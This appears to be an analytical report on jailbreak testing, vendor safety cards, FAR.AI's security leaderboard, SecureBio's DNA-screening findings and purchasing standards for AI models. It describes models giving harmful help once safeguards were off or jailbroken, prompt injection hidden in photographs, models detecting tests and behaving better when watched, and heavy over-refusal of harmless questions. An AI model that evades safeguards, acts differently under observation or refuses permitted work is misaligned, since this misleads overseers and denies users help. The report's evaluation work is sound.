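OpenAI and Anthropic came close to doing this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. An ordinary customer could not have run the tests the same way, because both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models to keep filters from interrupting.

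OpenAI reported that the Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, but slightly outperformed o3 when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They declined because their answers might be wrong, not because the requests were harmful, and this made them considerably less useful. In the same test, o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes.

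Anthropic used simulated users and situations to look for misuse and other bad behaviour. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with clearly harmful tasks. But it concluded that, overall, o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models.

Anthropic's praise for o3 is more convincing than OpenAI's finding that its own models were harder to jailbreak, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. OpenAI had also developed its tests while working on its own models, which may have given o3 an advantage. OpenAI warned that the exercise was not an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

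Even so, the exercise ran the same tests on both companies' models, which system cards seldom do. It has not become a routine part of releases. A year later, the jailbreak results for the GPT-6 family included no Claude models. GPT-5 and all its successors came out too late for the 2025 tests.

### What vendors can find, and what they can miss

Vendors can test a new model before outsiders can buy it. OpenAI published five rounds of safety results between 3 September and 17 November 2026: first for GPT-6 Astra, then for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and then in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (all 2026). FAR.AI's ranking still showed July's models in November.

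Vendors also have access to information that outside testers lack. OpenAI's own attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the rules that its safeguards apply, which helped them work out why an attack had failed. One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the attacking models. It found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it added protections against them.

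Some vendors also publish unfavorable results. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with reporting plainly that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse.

The main weakness of vendor testing is that the vendor chooses what to measure and which result to put first. In the overview of its GPT-6 card, OpenAI says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's detailed results show a trade-off for biology, where Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with Sol's 1.1%.

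An outside test in the same card shows a larger trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its BioTIER benchmark on both models with their safeguards on:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Separation | 2.7 | 2.6 |

The last row applies the formula Zhang and colleagues use to separate judgement from caution. By that measure, Astra was no better than Sol at telling the two kinds of request apart and had mainly become stricter. The same calculation on OpenAI's own biology figures shows a clear improvement, from 3.9 for Sol to 4.9 for Astra. This check is rough because OpenAI counts safe replies instead of refusals, but a biologist choosing between the models would get a different impression from each test.

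Vendors can also miss a fault or learn of it late. In October 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help evading the safety screening of DNA orders. With the biology classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of them, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the full safeguards on, the system blocked every request throughout, so a tester with ordinary access would not have seen the fault.

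OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the benchmark, even without the classifiers. Because the same benchmark had exposed the fault, the perfect score doesn't show whether the repair also works on other requests.

Even comparisons between a vendor's own models can mislead, because models increasingly detect tests and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. When OpenAI reran real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of it. OpenAI did not measure this in its jailbreak tests, where an obviously artificial prompt might be even easier to detect. Some of the improvement from one model to the next could therefore come from better detection of tests.

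## What do the rankings reveal about release and purchasing decisions?

A ranking shows how well a vendor's product resisted one set of attacks, but not why the vendor released it in that state. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shared first place in FAR.AI's July 2026 test. Four months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). So a vendor can lead a ranking and still consider its safeguards too weak for its next model.

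### One model, two products

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The two cost the same. A tester who attacked both with cybersecurity requests would probably rank them far apart, but because of whom Anthropic trusts with each product rather than how it trained the model.

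Strict filters may let a vendor release a model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The filters could still interrupt a few customers far more often than that. If 4% of all sessions concerned security work, and the filters interrupted all of those sessions and no others, the average would be only 4%.

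Other vendors also give different customers different access, as OpenAI does with its specialised cybersecurity models. Google gave cybersecurity defenders early access to Gemini 4 Carbon but did not permanently restrict the model to them.

The best evidence on SpaceXAI comes from comparing two successive models. Timm and colleagues report that expert-guided attacks in FAR.AI's test produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. SpaceXAI's defences evidently improved in biology, where the potential harm is greatest, but not in the other domains.

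### Why one vendor ranks below another

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the differences reflect vendors' choices rather than limits of technology, because other vendors already run the defences that would close the gaps. The pattern of filter blocks supports this, since Google and SpaceXAI had effective filters for biology but not for most other domains.

But according to the same post, the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. A vendor that started late may be unable to catch up before its next release, even if it now wants to. Its low rank would then reflect a choice it made a year ago.

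Differences in refusal policy explain little of FAR.AI's ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 refused nearly all the harmful requests without a jailbreak, so both vendors meant to refuse them. These differences matter more in tests that include adult content or legal advice.

Rushed releases don't explain the results well either. FAR.AI tested in two rounds, two weeks apart. In the second round, it tested newer flagships from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, but had none from Google. Google still ranked below two of the three. Counting releases is a crude way to measure haste, though, because it doesn't show how long each vendor spent testing.

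A vendor's market may also affect its rank. Google leaves Gemini's adjustable filters off by default, which suits developers who want to set their own rules. Anthropic keeps Fable's filters on and requires customers to apply if they want fewer restrictions. These filter settings can't fully explain Gemini's results, because Google says customers can't adjust its protections against weapons and cyberattacks.

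Separating these explanations would take internal records, such as safety budgets and the dates each filter went live. Anthropic has disclosed that it moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Those figures support the investment explanation for Anthropic, but are of little use for comparing vendors without similar figures from the other three.

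A high rank for refusing harmful requests also leaves out much of what people mean by a safe company. Days before the company's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that critics were especially worried about the use of AI to build more capable AI, which no jailbreak test measures.

### Anthropic's pause

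Anthropic announced two decisions on 30 November, which some headlines conflated: a pause in general releases and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

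The training delay is weaker evidence about misuse. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that its main purposes were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it.

The pause on releases will affect future rankings. Fable 5.2 went on sale three weeks before the announcement, so testers may have to compare it with newer models from rivals. Attackers will also have longer to study it, although Anthropic can still update its filters. Claude's rank could therefore fall during the pause because rivals improved or attackers learned more, even if Anthropic changed nothing.

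### Does the weakest model set the risk?

FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole market depends largely on the weakest frontier model an attacker can reach. An attacker refused by one model will probably try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race over whether the attacker first gives up, is noticed by security staff or finds a model that complies. On this view, a strong safeguard at one vendor mostly sends attackers to other vendors.

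The argument is strongest if switching is easy, if nobody catches the attacker along the way and if the models are equally capable.

Switching between vendors looks easy for an attacker. FAR.AI sent the same attacks to all four vendors through their ordinary programming interfaces, and an attacker with a few accounts could do the same. Restricted products such as Mythos are harder to reach because customers need approval.

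Detection changes the result more. Suppose an attacker tries four equally capable models in random order and succeeds on reaching a weak one. At each strong model, there is a chance *d* that someone catches the attacker before the next attempt. If two of the four models are weak, the attacker meets no strong model first in half of the possible orders, one in a third and two in a sixth. The chance of success is therefore

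*1/2 + 1/3 × (1 − d) + 1/6 × (1 − d)²*

The table also shows the result if only one of the four is weak.

| Chance of being caught at each strong model | Success with two weak models | Success with one weak model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 87% | 74% |
| 50% | 71% | 47% |

Every strong model helps if attackers can be caught, but otherwise only the weakest model matters, and repairing one of two weak models achieves nothing. "Caught" here means that the attacker can't try another vendor. Closing one account doesn't ensure that, so vendors would have to share warnings or alert the police. A published ranking also lets an attacker go directly to a weak model. This harm is probably small, since FAR.AI needed only $58 on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

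The most doubtful premise is that the models are equally capable. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model anyone can download, to draft many of their harmful requests and to write the sample answers from which they built their scoring lists. If that copy could help an attacker as much as the commercial flagships can, attackers could use it instead, and better safeguards at Google or SpaceXAI would change very little. The case for stronger commercial safeguards therefore depends on commercial models giving more dangerous help than open ones. They may well do so, because an open model's answers can contain the right kind of detail without being accurate enough to use.

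The commercial vendors are closer in capability. Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, a dangerous ability that appears first in a well-defended model could appear in a poorly defended one within months.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in June 2026, when a US order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 led it to suspend the model for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the jailbreak behind the order found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*, names GPT-5.5 as one of those models.

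If Anthropic was right about the flaws, removing Fable 5 didn't protect anyone from that particular attack. Fable 5 could still have posed additional risk, because Anthropic itself said the model exceeded anything it had previously made generally available. FAR.AI uses the existence of weaker models to demand more of the vendors that sell them, while Anthropic used it to argue against restricting a stronger one.

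A vendor can also write this reasoning into its own rules. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. A jailbreak ranking could be part of the evidence for such a decision, so publishing one might lead high-ranked vendors to weaken their safeguards, as well as encourage low-ranked vendors to strengthen theirs.

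The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, permits a lighter assessment of a model that is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, but only if the vendor knows the reference model's capabilities and safeguards well. Vendors seldom know that much about a competitor's closed model, and a ranking would not give them that information.

### A minimum standard instead of a ranking

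FAR.AI published a pass-or-fail standard with its leaderboard. In version 1.0, Timm and colleagues expect a model to withstand a set of common jailbreak techniques and combinations of them. No known or easily found variant of these techniques should reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Judged by universal jailbreaks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 fell short of the standard in July, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

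A vendor can meet the standard by copying what others already do. The measures Timm and colleagues recommend include monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and screening inputs and outputs with independent filters. They also want vendors to make models give more weight to trusted instructions and to test jailbreaks in combination.

A standard has some advantages over a ranking. Every vendor can pass, so none has to come last. Chance differences between the leaders don't matter if they both pass, and a buyer can exclude products that fail without deciding whether two good ones really differ. FAR.AI suggests that governments use the standard in public purchasing, in international talks, and to decide where to spend limited testing budgets.

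The standard would need more work before it could be used as a condition of purchase. Words such as "reasonable" and "readily discoverable" are too vague for a contract, which would have to specify the set of attacks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the date. An attack that works on 70% of requests would not count as universal, though it could be very useful to a criminal. The standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model, and it sets no limit on over-refusal, so a system that refused everything would pass.

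The standard would also have left a government with only two of the four vendors to choose from in July. That might be sensible for an agency that handles dangerous biological research. For an office that wants help with letters, it would restrict competition for little benefit, unless the government mainly wanted to press the other two vendors to improve. FAR.AI based the standard on defences already in use, so it can raise weak vendors to the level of the leaders but can't show whether the leaders are safe enough.

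### Choosing a model for an app that accepts photographs

Suppose a hardware retailer wants an app that lets customers photograph something broken and ask how to repair it. Most requests will be harmless, but a customer might ask for help bypassing a gas boiler's safety valve or opening someone else's lock. A photograph might also contain a written command for the model to ignore the retailer's instructions.

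FAR.AI's ranking covers weapons and cyberattacks, so it is a poor guide to this app. Wang and colleagues' *MMJailBench* is more relevant because it compares typed instructions with instructions inside images. *Reading Scene States* and *SayDo* are even more relevant because the danger in their tests often comes from what the picture shows. None of these three compares all four vendors' current flagships, so the retailer could use them to decide what to test but not which model to choose.

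The company would then need its own photographs. In this invented example, staff prepare 300 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble real customers' questions, including pictures of knives, bare wires and drain cleaner. They test three models and count the answers that could lead to serious injury or crime.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously harmful answers (of 300) | 0 | 2 | 15 |
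| Harmless requests refused (of 1,000) | 120 | 20 | 10 |

Model Z fails on 5% of the harmful requests, so the retailer can drop it. X ranks first by attack success rate, but its lead of two answers over Y could be due to chance. Even with zero failures in 300 requests, a model's true failure rate could be as high as about 1%. X also refuses six times as many harmless requests as Y. The retailer should read Y's two bad answers and find out whether a filter or a clearer system prompt would prevent them. If either would, Y is the better choice.

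The staff should run this test on the whole app. The app's system prompt and filters could make it safer than published figures for a bare model suggest, but other parts could make it less safe. For example, if the app shrinks each photograph before sending it to the model, a warning label may become unreadable. The staff should also include cases where a customer insists after a refusal, and record which model wrote each reply.

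The retailer should fix the model version where the vendor allows it and repeat the test before moving to a new one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that attack success rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, which suggests that even a minor update can matter. Vendors can also change filters without changing the model's name, so regular retests are worthwhile even if the version stays the same.

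With 300 harmful requests, though, the retailer will notice only large changes. If the rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 5%, the margin of error would be about 2.9 points, barely less than the 3-point rise. The retailer would often learn more from reading the new harmful answers than from the change in the rate.

### Cisco's three-point and fifteen-point rules

Conley and Chang propose two numerical rules for deciding when a model needs a closer look. These rules are among the few published attempts to base a purchasing or release procedure on jailbreak results.

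Under the three-point rule, the tester compares a new release with the old one on the three attack methods and the three kinds of content with the highest attack success rates. If any of these rates rises by more than three percentage points, the organisation could hold the release for review.

Cisco chose three points because the largest margin of error for any model on the full set of 2,006 single prompts was 2.11 points. But if two releases each have that margin and the errors are independent, the margin for the difference is

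*√(2.11² + 2.11²) = 2.98*

A three-point threshold is therefore barely large enough for the full set, and the rule applies it to much smaller parts. Suppose one part has 200 prompts and an unchanged model fails on a quarter of them on average. Chance alone would raise its failure rate by more than three points about one time in four. Across six independent parts, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 80%. Using the same prompts for both releases would reduce this problem, but the threshold should still depend on the number of prompts.

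The rule can also miss important changes. A model whose rate rose from 2% to 4.9% would pass, although it had become more than twice as easy to attack. The rule would also miss a slow decline over several releases unless the tester compared each release with a fixed older baseline as well as with its predecessor.

Cisco's fifteen-point rule flags any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. It flags eight of the study's 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. A model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would pass, because the rule is based only on the difference between the two rates.

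A limit on each rate would be easier to justify because the rates measure how often a model fails. In Cisco's data, a 20% limit on the multi-turn rate would flag the same models except Nova 2 Lite. The same limit on the single-turn rate would flag Nova 2 Lite, which failed on about a third of single prompts. The 20% limit is also arbitrary, and a buyer should set it lower for more dangerous requests. The gap between the two rates is more useful as a warning that one kind of test can't replace the other.

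### Have rankings changed any decisions?

There seems to be no public case of a buyer switching vendors because of a jailbreak ranking. Conley and Chang say safety benchmarks inform purchasing decisions, but they give no example. Companies rarely explain why they chose a vendor, so rankings may have more influence than the public record shows.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes one way safety practices could spread through competition. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. A ranking could have the same effect by giving customers something specific to complain about. This is plausible, but it relies on one chief executive's account of his own company's influence.

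Investors may care as well. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. This suggests that slowing down doesn't always lower a vendor's share price, but a single day's price is weak evidence, and the stock had been trading for less than two weeks.

The clearest cases of outside testing affecting a release involve specific faults rather than rankings. The order against Fable 5 followed a report of one jailbreak, as far as Anthropic could tell from a letter that gave no details. According to Kanchwala in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic restored access in July with a new classifier after working with regulators. Four weeks later, FAR.AI published its ranking, which placed Fable 5 joint first. In October, SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade DNA screening when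 its classifiers were off, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. In both cases, the vendor received an example of a fault that it could reproduce and try to fix.
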